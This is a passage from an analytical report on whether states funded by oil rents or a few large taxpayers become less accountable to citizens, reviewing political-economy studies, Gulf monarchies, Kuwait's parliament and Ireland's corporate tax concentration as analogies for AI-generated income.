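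Ross tried to rule out the possibility that democracy raises taxes by comparing taxes in one year with the form of government later. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, call this highly imperfect because it assumes which change comes first. A government that planned to hold elections might raise taxes beforehand to pay for what it was about to promise. They also argue that earlier studies, including Ross's, used International Monetary Fund and World Bank data that had many gaps and often counted taxes on oil companies' profits together with ordinary taxes.

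They built a better dataset, which counts revenue from oil and mining as non-tax revenue even if the law calls it a tax. Their main measure, tax reliance, is the share of government revenue, excluding foreign aid, that comes from all other taxes. They compare it with a widely used democracy score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, for 159 countries between 1990 and 2010. In 29 countries, less than 60% of revenue came from ordinary taxes. Of those countries, only Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela had an average score of at least 50, a very generous threshold for democracy.

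Countries that rely on taxes differ from oil states in many other ways, so the researchers also used statistical models that allow for each country's earlier level of democracy and for fixed differences between countries. In their preferred model, a rise of ten percentage points in tax reliance is followed a year later by a rise of about 1.8 points in the democracy score. If the change in revenue lasts, the score eventually rises by about 14 points. But when they compare each country only with its own past, the effect is close to zero. They explain that this simpler method is biased and that their preferred model handles slow-changing variables better. But that model also draws on differences between countries, so it is harder to rule out that something else about those countries explains the result.

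The result changes when the researchers separate the two kinds of revenue. Non-tax revenue has a clear negative effect. An increase equal to 10% of GDP is followed a year later by a fall of about 2.6 points in the democracy score. Ordinary taxes have no reliable effect in the same model. Another method, which estimates the relationship in each country and averages the results, links higher taxes to more democracy, but the link disappears once the model includes population and civil war as well as national income.

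This result is some evidence against tax bargaining, because if democracy came mainly from taxpayers who demanded a say, countries that raised more tax should have become more democratic. Prichard and colleagues suggest that taxes may affect politics in ways too complex for such models to detect easily. Non-tax money may also harm democracy mainly in ways that have little to do with taxpayers, since a government can use it to buy support or fund repression. Both explanations are consistent with oil money having a negative effect, but only in the first do people gain power because they pay tax.

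The journal version of the study, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), concludes that changes in a government's sources of revenue affect democracy over the long term, but that short-term changes in oil wealth do not quickly lead to major political change. A government that came to need its taxpayers less might therefore look much the same for years. The study provides much stronger support for the general claim that a government's sources of revenue matter for its institutions than for the specific claim that paying tax gives people a say.

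### When representation comes first

The relationship may also work in the opposite direction, with people accepting taxes because they already have a say. Citizens who can vote out a government may pay more willingly, and they may vote for services that need higher taxes. Elites may even give more people the vote to justify taxes for public projects the elites want. *Building State and Citizen*, the 2017 draft of Weigel's study, takes this last possibility from work by the economists Lizzeri and Persico.

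Prichard and colleagues tested whether a country's past democracy score helps predict its taxes once its past taxes are known, and whether its past taxes help predict its democracy score once its past score is known. Each helped predict the other, and the evidence was about equally strong in both directions. This kind of test shows which changes tend to come first, but it cannot prove that one causes the other, because both might result from something else, such as a growing middle class.

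The historical account has critics too. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, finds that representation in Europe emerged where the state was already strong, not where weak rulers had to grant rights to get money, as the standard account holds. She also stresses how much taxation relied on coercion. Her account and Bates and Lien's model differ on what to expect when a ruler has little power over rich subjects. In the model, those subjects can win influence over policy because they are free to leave. In her account, such a ruler is less likely than a strong one to end up with a representative assembly.

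If representation came before taxation, it might survive when the government needs less tax, but that depends on why people got a say. If elites widened the vote because they needed consent to raise taxes, they would have less reason to extend or protect it once most of the money came from somewhere else. If representation grew out of a state strong enough to make its elites pay taxes, the more important question would be whether governments can still tax the rich and powerful when wages bring in less revenue.

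## Does oil income weaken democracy?

Much of the non-tax revenue that Prichard and colleagues link to lower democracy scores comes from oil, gas and mining. Oil is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less, because a small workforce can produce enough oil to fund a state. Political scientists have debated for more than twenty years whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic, an idea they call the political resource curse. They disagree partly because they measure oil wealth differently and compare different countries.

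### Measuring dependence on oil

A resource rent is what remains of a resource's sale price after the cost of extracting it. Economists often report rents as a share of GDP, which shows their size relative to the economy. Political scientists often use oil income per person, the value of the oil and gas a country produces divided by its population. Rents as a share of government revenue come closest to showing how little a government needs its citizens' taxes.

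Suppose country A is rich and its government owns the oil company, while country B is poor and foreign companies keep nine-tenths of its oil income. Suppose also that extraction costs nothing, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Dollars per person | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Oil income | 5,000 | 500 |
| Oil income that reaches the government | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total government revenue | 20,000 | 500 |
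| Oil as a share of GDP | 10% | 25% |
| Oil as a share of government revenue | 25% | 10% |

Country B looks more dependent on oil by share of GDP, and country A by the other two measures.

Whether Norway or Botswana looks more dependent on resources also depends on the measure. In 2010, according to *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017), raw materials made up 66% of Botswana's exports and 62% of Norway's, but resource rents were 9% of GDP in Norway and only 2.7% in Botswana. The World Bank's estimates of mineral wealth cover ten metals and minerals but exclude diamonds, Botswana's main export, which probably explains much of the low figure.

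Another weakness of measures based on shares is that they rise when the rest of the economy shrinks. If a dictator ruins his country's farms and factories, the country becomes more dependent on oil even if oil production does not increase, and a researcher might then conclude that oil caused the dictatorship. Oil income per person avoids most of this problem, but it does not show who keeps the money. Oil's share of government revenue does show that, but not how large the sum is. A government that gets half its revenue from oil might have 100 dollars per person to spend on its supporters, or 10,000.

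### The first large test

Most earlier work on whether oil weakens democracy had looked at the Middle East. Nearly all the oil states there had been authoritarian since independence, so there was little variation to explain. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, set out to test the idea outside that region, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured democracy with Polity scores, which rate how democratic or autocratic each government is, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. His model predicts a country's score from its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for its score at that time, its income, the Muslim share of its population, early OECD membership, and the year.

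A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on its democracy score over five years. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Oil's effect shrank by about 40% when Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, but it remained statistically significant. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, compared with 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

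Ross proposed three explanations for how oil income could weaken democracy. Under the rentier effect, a government with oil money taxes people less, so they demand less of it. It also spends more on patronage and keeps independent groups from forming. Under the repression effect, the government spends the money on soldiers and police. Under the modernization effect, an oil economy can grow without giving people more education or moving them into specialised jobs, so they don't gain the skills that would give them more power against elites.

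Ross tested such explanations by adding a measure of each to his model and checking how much oil's effect shrank. Adding the share of revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes reduced the effect by 17%, government consumption by 7% and military spending by 6%. The tax share is the closest of these measures to tax bargaining, but it stopped predicting democracy when he measured it two or three years before democracy instead of one. Tax bargaining may therefore explain only a small part of the harm, although a crude measure of taxation would understate that part.

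Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves over time. The later dispute centered on this result.

### Comparing a country with its own past

Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it found oil. A comparison between Saudi Arabia and Denmark would therefore blame oil for a difference that already existed. Country fixed effects are the usual remedy. In simplified form, a model that includes them, together with the same device for years, looks like this:

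Democracy score = a + y + b × oil income

Here a is a number for each country that stays the same every year, y is a number for each year that is the same for every country, and b is the effect of oil. The term a accounts for everything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial past, including what nobody can measure. The term y accounts for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. The estimate of b therefore depends on whether a country's score falls, relative to the world trend, when its oil income rises above its own average.

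The method does not use lasting differences between countries. If oil had kept a monarchy in power since before the data began, and its oil income had barely changed since, the model would attribute the absence of democracy to the country's constant term, a. The method is also poorly suited to detecting effects that build up over decades, because it mostly compares nearby years.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier researchers had been misled by permanent differences between countries and had used data covering too few years. They collected data going back to 1800. In their fixed-effects model of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight countries and rise in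 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They argue that studying only resource-rich countries cannot show what would have happened to them without the resources. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 after a boom while a similar state's score rises from 20 to 50 without oil, the oil state has gained ten points but fallen 20 points behind the other. Actual scores roughly followed this pattern after the mid-1970s, with both groups becoming more democratic but the oil states more slowly. Haber and Menaldo had also compared oil states with others in their regions. When Andersen and Ross repeated that comparison and let the effect of oil change after 1980, the estimated effect became more negative in all four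 tests, and the change was statistically significant in three.

They allowed for a change because the oil industry had changed. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents from oil in the developing world. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Few countries produced much oil for most of the period in Haber and Menaldo's data. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth per person in a year. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006.

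| Chance of a transition to democracy in a given year | Countries without oil | Countries with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Countries count as having oil if they produce at least $100 worth per person. At the yearly rates after 1980, a country would have had about a 56% chance of a transition to democracy over the 22 years without oil, and 29% with it. For countries producing more than $500 worth per person, the yearly chance after 1980 was only 0.74%.

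These rates do not adjust for other differences between the groups, but the result also holds with country and year fixed effects. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year in which the change is assumed to have happened. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross explain that governments took control of their oil at different times, so no single year fits them all. They believe control of the rents caused the change but say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation. By their estimates, oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984.

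Missing data may have hidden part of the effect. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually drop any country and year with a gap, so their samples lean towards democracies. Lall (2017) instead filled the gaps with several sets of statistical estimates. His results support Andersen and Ross's finding that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations.

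Other studies agree more on the direction of oil's effect on democracy than on the conditions under which it occurs. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a non-trivial negative link between oil and democracy. The link varied considerably between regions and with countries' economic and political institutions. He found little sign that oil weakens democracy by slowing urbanisation, but it may do so partly by holding back education. Combining studies reduces their chance errors but not the mistakes that most of them share, such as dropping incomplete data.

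### Discoveries, coups and declining wells

Oil income is partly a result of politics. Governments decide how much to pump, and companies prefer to invest where they trust the courts. Rich democracies invest far more in extraction than other countries, which could make oil appear to strengthen democracy when democracy increases oil income. Oil discoveries provide better evidence because their timing and size depend more on geology and luck. Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) uses discoveries and finds that oil reduces democracy, although Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* counts Tsui's paper among the studies in which oil helps countries that are already democratic. Discoveries are still not completely random, because companies choose where to drill.

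Brausmann and Grieg find that oil and gas discoveries help autocratic leaders stay in power, mainly because rivals wait longer before attacking and, to a lesser extent, because their attacks fail more often.

Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, distinguish dictatorships that give way to democracy from those replaced by another dictatorship. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, they find that oil income protects regimes from rival autocrats but does not make democratisation less likely. Oil income also raises military spending, which may discourage coups. Oil may therefore reduce the power of generals and rival factions over the ruler more than that of ordinary citizens. If so, oil states are weaker evidence that citizens lose leverage when a government stops needing their money.

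Wright and colleagues disagree with Andersen and Ross about democratisation, but both results are compatible with the weaker claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Ross (2013) calls the evidence for this claim robust in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research. A regime can last longer because either citizens or the military are less likely to remove it.

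There is some evidence that the effect reverses when a country's oil runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) reports that governments become more democratic as production declines. This fits the idea that rulers who need their citizens again must offer them more. After the government of Kananga lost its diamonds, for example, it at least promised to spend the new tax on development. But production can also fall because a regime is already in trouble, so a decline caused by war or sanctions is weaker evidence than one caused by wells running dry.

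### Norway, Botswana and the order of events

*Natural resources curse or blessing* (Van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich economies whose success needs explaining. They show that resource wealth does not always ruin a country, but two exceptions cannot disprove an average tendency. Their reputation also rests largely on economic success, which is possible under an unaccountable government. Chirkova lists them with Australia, Canada, Chile and Malaysia because their economies grew and diversified.

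The usual explanation for why some resource-rich countries stay democratic is that good institutions came before the money, as they did in Norway. Botswana fits this less well, because it found its first large diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence, when its parliament was still new. It kept holding elections, but the same party won every national one until 2024, nearly sixty years later.

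Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus*, test the explanation with V-Dem data. They find an oil curse when they leave earlier institutions out of the model, and a weaker one when they control for the rule of law. The curse disappears in Latin America but not in the oil-dependent economies of the Middle East and North Africa. These results support the idea that institutions matter, but oil may itself have weakened the rule of law. If so, controlling for the rule of law hides part of the harm that oil did.

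In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. One possible reason is that a government with oil money can help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. Garfinkel's prediction about automation depends on the opposite case, in which people without work vote to take the owners' wealth.

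Venezuela shows how the result can depend on the period studied. It became a democracy in 1958, long after it began producing oil, and gave asylum to exiles from the region's dictatorships in the 1970s. The government nationalised the industry in 1976, oil prices fell in the 1980s, and democracy eroded gradually after Hugo Chávez won power in 1998. In a study ending in 1990, Venezuela would have looked like an oil producer that stayed democratic. Its democracy also declined after a loss of oil income, so the same history could support the theory that dependence on oil weakens democracy or the theory that economic failure does.

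### How far income from AI would resemble oil

Drago and Laine base the intelligence curse on oil states, so it matters which features of oil income weaken democracy. Ross, following the economist Hazem Beblawi, defines a rentier state as one whose rents come from foreigners, go straight to the state and take few people to produce. Highly automated companies would also employ few people, but much of their income would come from customers at home and would reach shareholders before the government taxed any of it.

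If Andersen and Ross are right that oil did no visible harm to democracy while private companies kept most of the rents, moderate taxes on AI companies might be fairly safe. But by the estimate they cite, governments already took half of oil profits in the early 1960s, which leaves some doubt about their explanation. In the 1970s the governments' share rose, but so did the profits, because prices jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79. If state ownership did the damage, the main danger would be a state-owned AI industry, but if the amount of money governments received did it, a heavy tax on extremely profitable private companies could have the same effect. The two changes came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects using the history of oil.

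An oil field cannot move, so a government can demand a larger share without losing the oil. A company cannot easily move an existing data centre, but it can build the next one in another country or book its profits there. This limits how much a government can collect and puts the owners of computing power in a position like that of the merchants in Bates and Lien's model. A government that lived on taxes from a few such companies might need its citizens less but still have to listen closely to the companies. Data centres also do not run dry as oil wells do, so the government might never have to turn back to its citizens for money.

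Today's rich democracies would already have long-established institutions when this income arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from democratising but has no average effect on existing democracies, which is some reason for optimism. However, Norway's government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it still needs working taxpayers. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can absorb a large windfall, but much weaker evidence about a democracy whose government could do without most of its people's taxes.

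## The Gulf monarchies: governments that need little work or tax from their citizens

Six monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula depend much less than Norway on their citizens' taxes, though none is a democracy. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman live largely on oil and gas, and foreigners do most of the work in their private companies. Gulf rulers refuse most demands for a say in government, but they spend heavily on their citizens and sometimes back down when citizens complain. That suggests citizens have more leverage than they would if it came only from governments needing their labour and money.

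### Rentier theory

In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for countries that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) applied the idea to the Arab oil exporters. Its definition, which Ross adopted, required the rent to come from abroad, because rent that citizens pay one another needs a productive domestic economy to support it. At the time, the Arab oil states got more than 90% of their budget revenue from oil, and no more than 2 to 3% of their workers produced the oil.

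Beblawi thought, as Ross later did, that untaxed citizens demand less of their government. He described such a state's budget as a list of promises to spend, with no bargain over who pays. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, similarly distinguished allocation states, which hand out income from abroad, from production states, which have to tax their domestic economies.

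Beblawi also described how the money reached people. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the government buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Citizens could also sponsor foreigners' businesses, lending their names for a share of the proceeds. When Kuwait's government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, some people sold their entitlement, using their citizenship certificates as proof.

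Later writers disputed the idea that oil money frees rulers from their societies. *Capital, Labor, and State* (2018), a handbook chapter on the Gulf economies, criticises rentier theorists for treating Gulf states as autonomous. Beblawi's own example supports the critics, because a sheikh who overpaid merchant families for their land presumably needed their goodwill.

### What the treasuries live on

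Oil supplied 54.6% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2025, according to the energy newsletter MEES, well below the 75% that Drago and Laine cite. Part of the fall came from cheaper oil. Oil revenue dropped 20% that year while other revenue rose about 1%, which implies that oil's share was about 60% in 2024. But non-oil revenue also tripled, from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion ($135 billion) in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia projects 2027 budget deficit at 3.6% of GDP*.

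The smaller states rely more heavily on oil and gas. Qatar budgeted for them to supply more than three-quarters of its revenue in 2025, and Oman budgeted for about two-thirds. Oman's revenue ended up 8% above budget because of oil and gas, according to GDN Online's *Oman public revenues for 2025 increase by 8 per cent*. Oil supplied nearly nine-tenths of Kuwait's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, and most of Bahrain's in 2024. The UAE is harder to compare because each of its seven emirates owns its own oil.

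The Saudi government expected to collect 397 billion riyals in taxes in 2026, a third of its revenue, according to *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on the budget. Even if all of this tax came out of wages, the labour-linked share of revenue could not exceed 33%. Citizens' work contributes much less, since the kingdom has no income tax on wages and foreign residents pay part of the VAT. In the average OECD country, social contributions and income tax on wages make up about 42% of tax revenue, and consumption taxes paid out of wages bring the share to roughly 60%.

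Many Saudis also earn their living from the state. The government spent 575 billion riyals on its employees in 2025, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget deficit rises to $73bn*, far more than it expected to collect from all taxes in 2026. When a civil servant pays VAT, the treasury gets back part of the salary it paid.

### Who does the work

Close to 20 million foreigners work in the six states, according to the London School of Economics (LSE). Foreigners held roughly four in five private-sector jobs in Saudi Arabia in 2025, and they make up about nine in ten residents of Qatar and the UAE. In Kuwait, citizens were only 4.5% of private-sector employees but three-quarters of government staff, according to older statistics cited in *Trait emotional intelligence profiles of professionals in Kuwait*, a 2023 psychology paper. Steffen Hertog, who studies the region's labour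 markets at the LSE, wrote in a paper quoted by Al-Bab (2013) that most citizens with paid work across the region had public jobs.

The private economies of the Gulf would stop without these foreign workers, yet the workers have little power. Sponsorship rules restrict their freedom to change jobs, they cannot vote, and a government can deport those who strike. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they are hard to replace and can act together without losing their right to stay. By contrast, Gulf governments could replace much of their citizens' work but cannot easily send those citizens away.

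### New taxes without new parliaments

Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced VAT at 5% in January 2018. Bahrain introduced it in 2019 and Oman in 2021. Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15% in 2020. The UAE began taxing company profits at 9% in 2023. Oman plans the region's first personal income tax for 2028, at 5% on yearly income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000), which would affect about 1% of the population.

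None of these taxes led to a significant organised campaign for an elected legislature with power over the budget, which is evidence against the idea that taxes make people demand representation. In Oman, protests broke out about five weeks after VAT began, but the protesters mainly wanted jobs. Demands for political rights in the Gulf had peaked in 2011, when citizens paid almost no tax. Bahrainis rose up against their government that year, and 133 people in the UAE signed a petition for a fully elected national council with the power to make laws. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), still placed Saudi Arabia among the world's lowest scorers for liberal democracy in 2025, after a decade in which the kingdom's non-oil revenue tripled.

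This is weak evidence against tax bargaining. Tax collectors in Kananga went door to door, and people could refuse to pay them. VAT is included in the price of goods, so shoppers can avoid it only by not buying. Many of the people who pay it are foreigners without political rights. The UAE also jailed dozens of people linked to the reform movement in 2013, so people may have stayed silent about later taxes more out of fear than consent.

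Citizens might also object to new taxes without wanting a parliament. *Refinancing the Rentier State*, a study of opinion on such reforms in the Gulf, points out that rentier theory does not clearly predict citizens' preferences. They may want the old bargain back, in which the government gave them benefits in return for loyalty.

### What citizens can still get

*The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (Hertog, 2023) describes public jobs as the main way Gulf governments share oil money. Since the oil boom of 1973, most male citizens have come to expect a secure government job eventually, and governments have hired far more people than they need. Government jobs generally pay citizens better than private ones. In Bahrain, public wages took up 39.5% of government spending in 2021.

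| Average monthly wage of citizens | Year | Government | Private sector | Private as % of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain (dinars, median) | 2022 | 733 | 462 | 63% |
| Saudi Arabia (riyals) | 2020 | 11,668 | 8,031 | 69% |
| UAE (dirhams) | 2009 | 16,940 | 13,550 | 80% |
| Kuwait (dinars) | 2015 | 1,481 | 1,269 | 86% |

Dismissing these employees would anger a large share of citizens at once. Bahrain, which has less oil than its neighbours, offered staff voluntary retirement instead, as part of a $10 billion support agreement with other Gulf states. Governments with less oil money per person have mostly saved by hiring fewer people, so the burden has fallen on young citizens who were never hired. They compete for private work with low-paid migrants, and more than a third of Bahrainis in private jobs earned less than 350 dinars ($930) a month in 2022.

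*When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog 2025) describes these young people as a new social class with political consequences. Most public demonstrations in the region over the past decade or two have had economic motives, and protesters have typically asked for government jobs or help finding better-paid private ones. Governments have sometimes given in. Sultan Qaboos of Oman promised 50,000 jobs after protests in 2011, and his successor ordered the creation of up to 32,000 jobs after protests in 2021.

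Rulers have also reversed or softened cuts to benefits. In 2016, the Saudi king dismissed his water minister after an outcry over higher bills. Later that year the government cut allowances for public employees, but it restored them in April 2017. Kuwait raised petrol prices in 2016 and, under pressure from members of parliament, then offered Kuwaiti drivers 75 free litres a month. But complaints do not always work, as Saudi Arabia has kept its 15% VAT. A government that restores allowances may also do so because it has enough oil money that year to pay for them.

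These concessions show that rulers fear discontent even when they need little tax from citizens. Bahrain's rulers fear some citizens more than others. The security forces account for 55.4% of public spending on wages and are almost exclusively Sunni, like the ruling family, although many Bahrainis are Shia. The public payroll helps the government buy the loyalty of the people it would rely on in a crisis.

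Other leverage depends on personal connections. Ruling families divide ministries among their members, and tribal leaders and merchants can take requests to princes or governors in person. Relatives can sometimes restrain a ruler, and in 1964 senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud. In 2017, however, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained dozens of princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and made many of them hand over assets. Such access never gave ordinary citizens much say, and the detentions suggest it no longer protects the elite well either.

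### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait had the Gulf's most influential parliament until 2024. *The Wages of Oil* (Herb, 2015) compares Kuwait with the UAE, whose Federal National Council can only advise. Both countries have great oil wealth and few citizens, so oil wealth cannot explain the difference. Herb attributes Kuwait's parliament largely to the threat from Iraq, which claimed the country when it became independent in 1961. The emir needed Kuwaitis' support, so he agreed to a constitution with an elected National Assembly.

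Kuwait's National Assembly could question ministers and force them out, and in 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. Its members used this power partly to protect their voters' benefits, since most of those voters worked for the state. They resisted VAT and delayed a law that would have let the government borrow. Representation thus helped to keep taxes away in Kuwait, whereas the usual account of European history is that taxation led to representation. The Assembly may also have slowed efforts to diversify the economy, which the UAE's rulers could pursue without needing a parliament's approval.

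Earlier emirs had suspended the Assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. When Iraq invaded and occupied the country in 1990, the ruling family, in exile, needed the opposition's support and promised to restore the constitution. The Assembly returned in 1992. Both its creation and its return therefore came when the rulers needed their people's loyalty against an outside enemy.

In May 2024, Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, which Nord and colleagues describe as indefinite. They list Kuwait among ten newly identified autocratizers, countries becoming substantially less democratic. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with limits on the executive, the rule of law and individual liberties, fell by 0.167 between 2023 and 2025. V-Dem classified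 Kuwait as a closed autocracy, its least democratic category, before and after the suspension.

An assembly that controls taxes can threaten to cut off a ruler's income, but Kuwait's assembly could not. The emir kept receiving oil money after he closed it, and in 2025 his government passed by decree the kind of borrowing law that members had blocked. The case fits the idea that an elected body without a fiscal role is easy to suspend.

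Kuwait's record suggests that a parliament can survive for a long time in a state that barely taxes its citizens if the ruler has another reason to keep it, but that it is in danger once that reason weakens. The National Assembly lasted for about six decades, with two interruptions, while citizens paid almost no tax. Its fate does not show that a fiscal role would have saved it. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021, although the Tunisian state relies mostly on taxes.

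### Weak leverage and living standards

The *Position* paper on token taxes claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil, live in "abject poverty". It uses this to argue that governments stop looking after people whose work they no longer need. The poverty claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi GDP should reach about 5.36 trillion riyals by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026), and the country had 35.3 million residents in 2024, according to the IMF (2026). That is about $40,000 a person. GDP per person doesn't measure how income is shared, but Saudis in private jobs earned about $2,100 a month in 2020, and public employees earned more. Oman is poorer, with a GDP of roughly $20,000 a person, but it is still far from a country where most citizens are destitute.

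Venezuela fits the description better. Household surveys around 2020 found that most people could not afford enough food, but this followed years of economic collapse and was not simply neglect by a government with plenty of oil money.

Gulf citizens have little power to remove or direct their governments, yet most live fairly well. This counts against Drago and Laine's prediction that states will stop investing in people once they get nothing back. Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget sets aside 544 billion riyals, or 39% of spending, for education, health, social development and municipal services, about twice as much as for the military. Some of that spending serves an economic purpose, because the government wants Saudis to fill jobs that foreigners now do. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be in a fully automated economy, where educating people would bring no such return.

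Gulf citizens can also lose benefits that depend on a ruler's choices. Young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia can no longer count on the government jobs their parents expected, and they had no chance to vote on the change.

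## When a few companies pay much of the tax

Gulf governments largely control the oil that pays for them, but a government that gets much of its tax from a few large companies has to worry about what those companies want. Ireland is the best-documented example among rich democracies.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of tax that comes from the three or ten largest payers. It shows how much they pay together but not how they divide it. Economists often add a concentration index, which squares each payer's share and sums the results:

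H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the largest payer's share of the tax, s₂ is the second largest payer's share, and so on. H equals 1 if one company pays everything and is close to 0 if thousands pay equal amounts. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same H.

Neither measure shows what the government would lose if a company left. A rough formula for that is:

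Loss = C + P − R

C is the company's corporate tax, P is the tax on its employees' pay, and R is the tax the treasury recovers when those employees find other work.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each collect 1,000 crowns of tax, including 200 from companies. In each, 80 small companies pay 1 crown apiece and three large ones pay the other 120. Northland's large companies pay 60, 40 and 20 crowns, while Southland's pay 40 each. The largest company's staff pay 16 crowns of tax on their wages, and half of them would soon find similar jobs if the company left.

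| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Top three's share of corporate tax | 60% | 60% |
| Concentration index | 0.142 | 0.122 |
| Equivalent number of equal payers | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Loss if the largest company leaves (crowns) | 68 | 48 |
| Loss as a share of all tax | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The top three companies pay the same share in both countries, but Northland could lose more if a single company left. The index reflects this difference but not the size of corporate tax in the budget. If every company paid a tenth as much, the index would not change, although losing the largest one would matter far less. The loss as a share of all revenue is therefore the best guide to a company's leverage, but it requires the most guesswork.

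### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Corporation tax grew from 4% of Irish tax revenue in 1984 to 31% in 2025, according to *Corporation tax* (2026) by Cronin, an economist at Ireland's budget watchdog, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council. In *More concentration, more risk* (2026), he estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of corporation tax in 2024, or roughly €13 billion. Two of them, both technology companies, together paid almost 40%. The top ten paid almost 60%, up from about a third in 2008. The top ten's 2024 share is an official figure, and Revenue, the Irish tax authority, reports the same share for 2025 in *Corporation Tax* (2026).

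Corporation tax is only part of the government's income. In 2024, Ireland collected €97.1 billion in tax and another €18.1 billion in social contributions (Cronin 2026, *More than corporation tax*). These totals give the following shares.

| 2024 | € billion | % of corporation tax | % of all tax | % of tax and social contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two technology groups | almost 11 | almost 40 | 11 | 9 |
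| Top three groups | 13 | 46 | 13 | 11 |
| Top ten groups | 16.7 | 59 | 17 | 15 |

The top ten companies also account for about 4% of the country's payroll taxes (income tax and social contributions on wages). Cronin puts this at €2.3 billion in 2025 and says the share has barely changed since 2021. Adding payroll taxes to their corporation tax raises the top ten's share of the country's tax and social contributions in 2024 to about 16%.

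In 2025, these groups' profits brought in more than eight times as much tax as their payrolls did. They had about 43,000 jobs on Revenue's records, in a country where about 2.8 million people work. Like oil income, this money depends on relatively few workers. But income tax and social contributions from everyone raised €53 billion in 2024, about four times as much as the top three groups' corporation tax, so the Irish government still depends more on people working than on a few companies.

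### Why the names are estimates

Ireland's tax authority does not identify the largest payers, and most large groups use an exemption that lets their Irish subsidiaries avoid publishing how much tax they pay. To work around this, Cronin (2023), in *Understanding Ireland's top corporation taxpayers*, added up the tax expense in the Irish subsidiaries' accounts for seven of the top ten groups and removed the part that seemed to relate to other countries. A company's tax expense can differ from what it pays in a given year, partly because of timing.

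The other three groups publish only combined accounts. Large companies pay 90% of their expected tax in the sixth and eleventh months of their financial year. One group paid in months when few other large companies did, so Cronin could infer its payments from the government's monthly receipts. For another, he assumed that 44% of its worldwide tax was paid outside the United States and that Ireland received three-quarters of that, an assumption he calls cruder than he would like. His estimate for the top ten in 2021 was €8.3 billion, close to the official €8.5 billion, but he overestimated their payments up to 2019.

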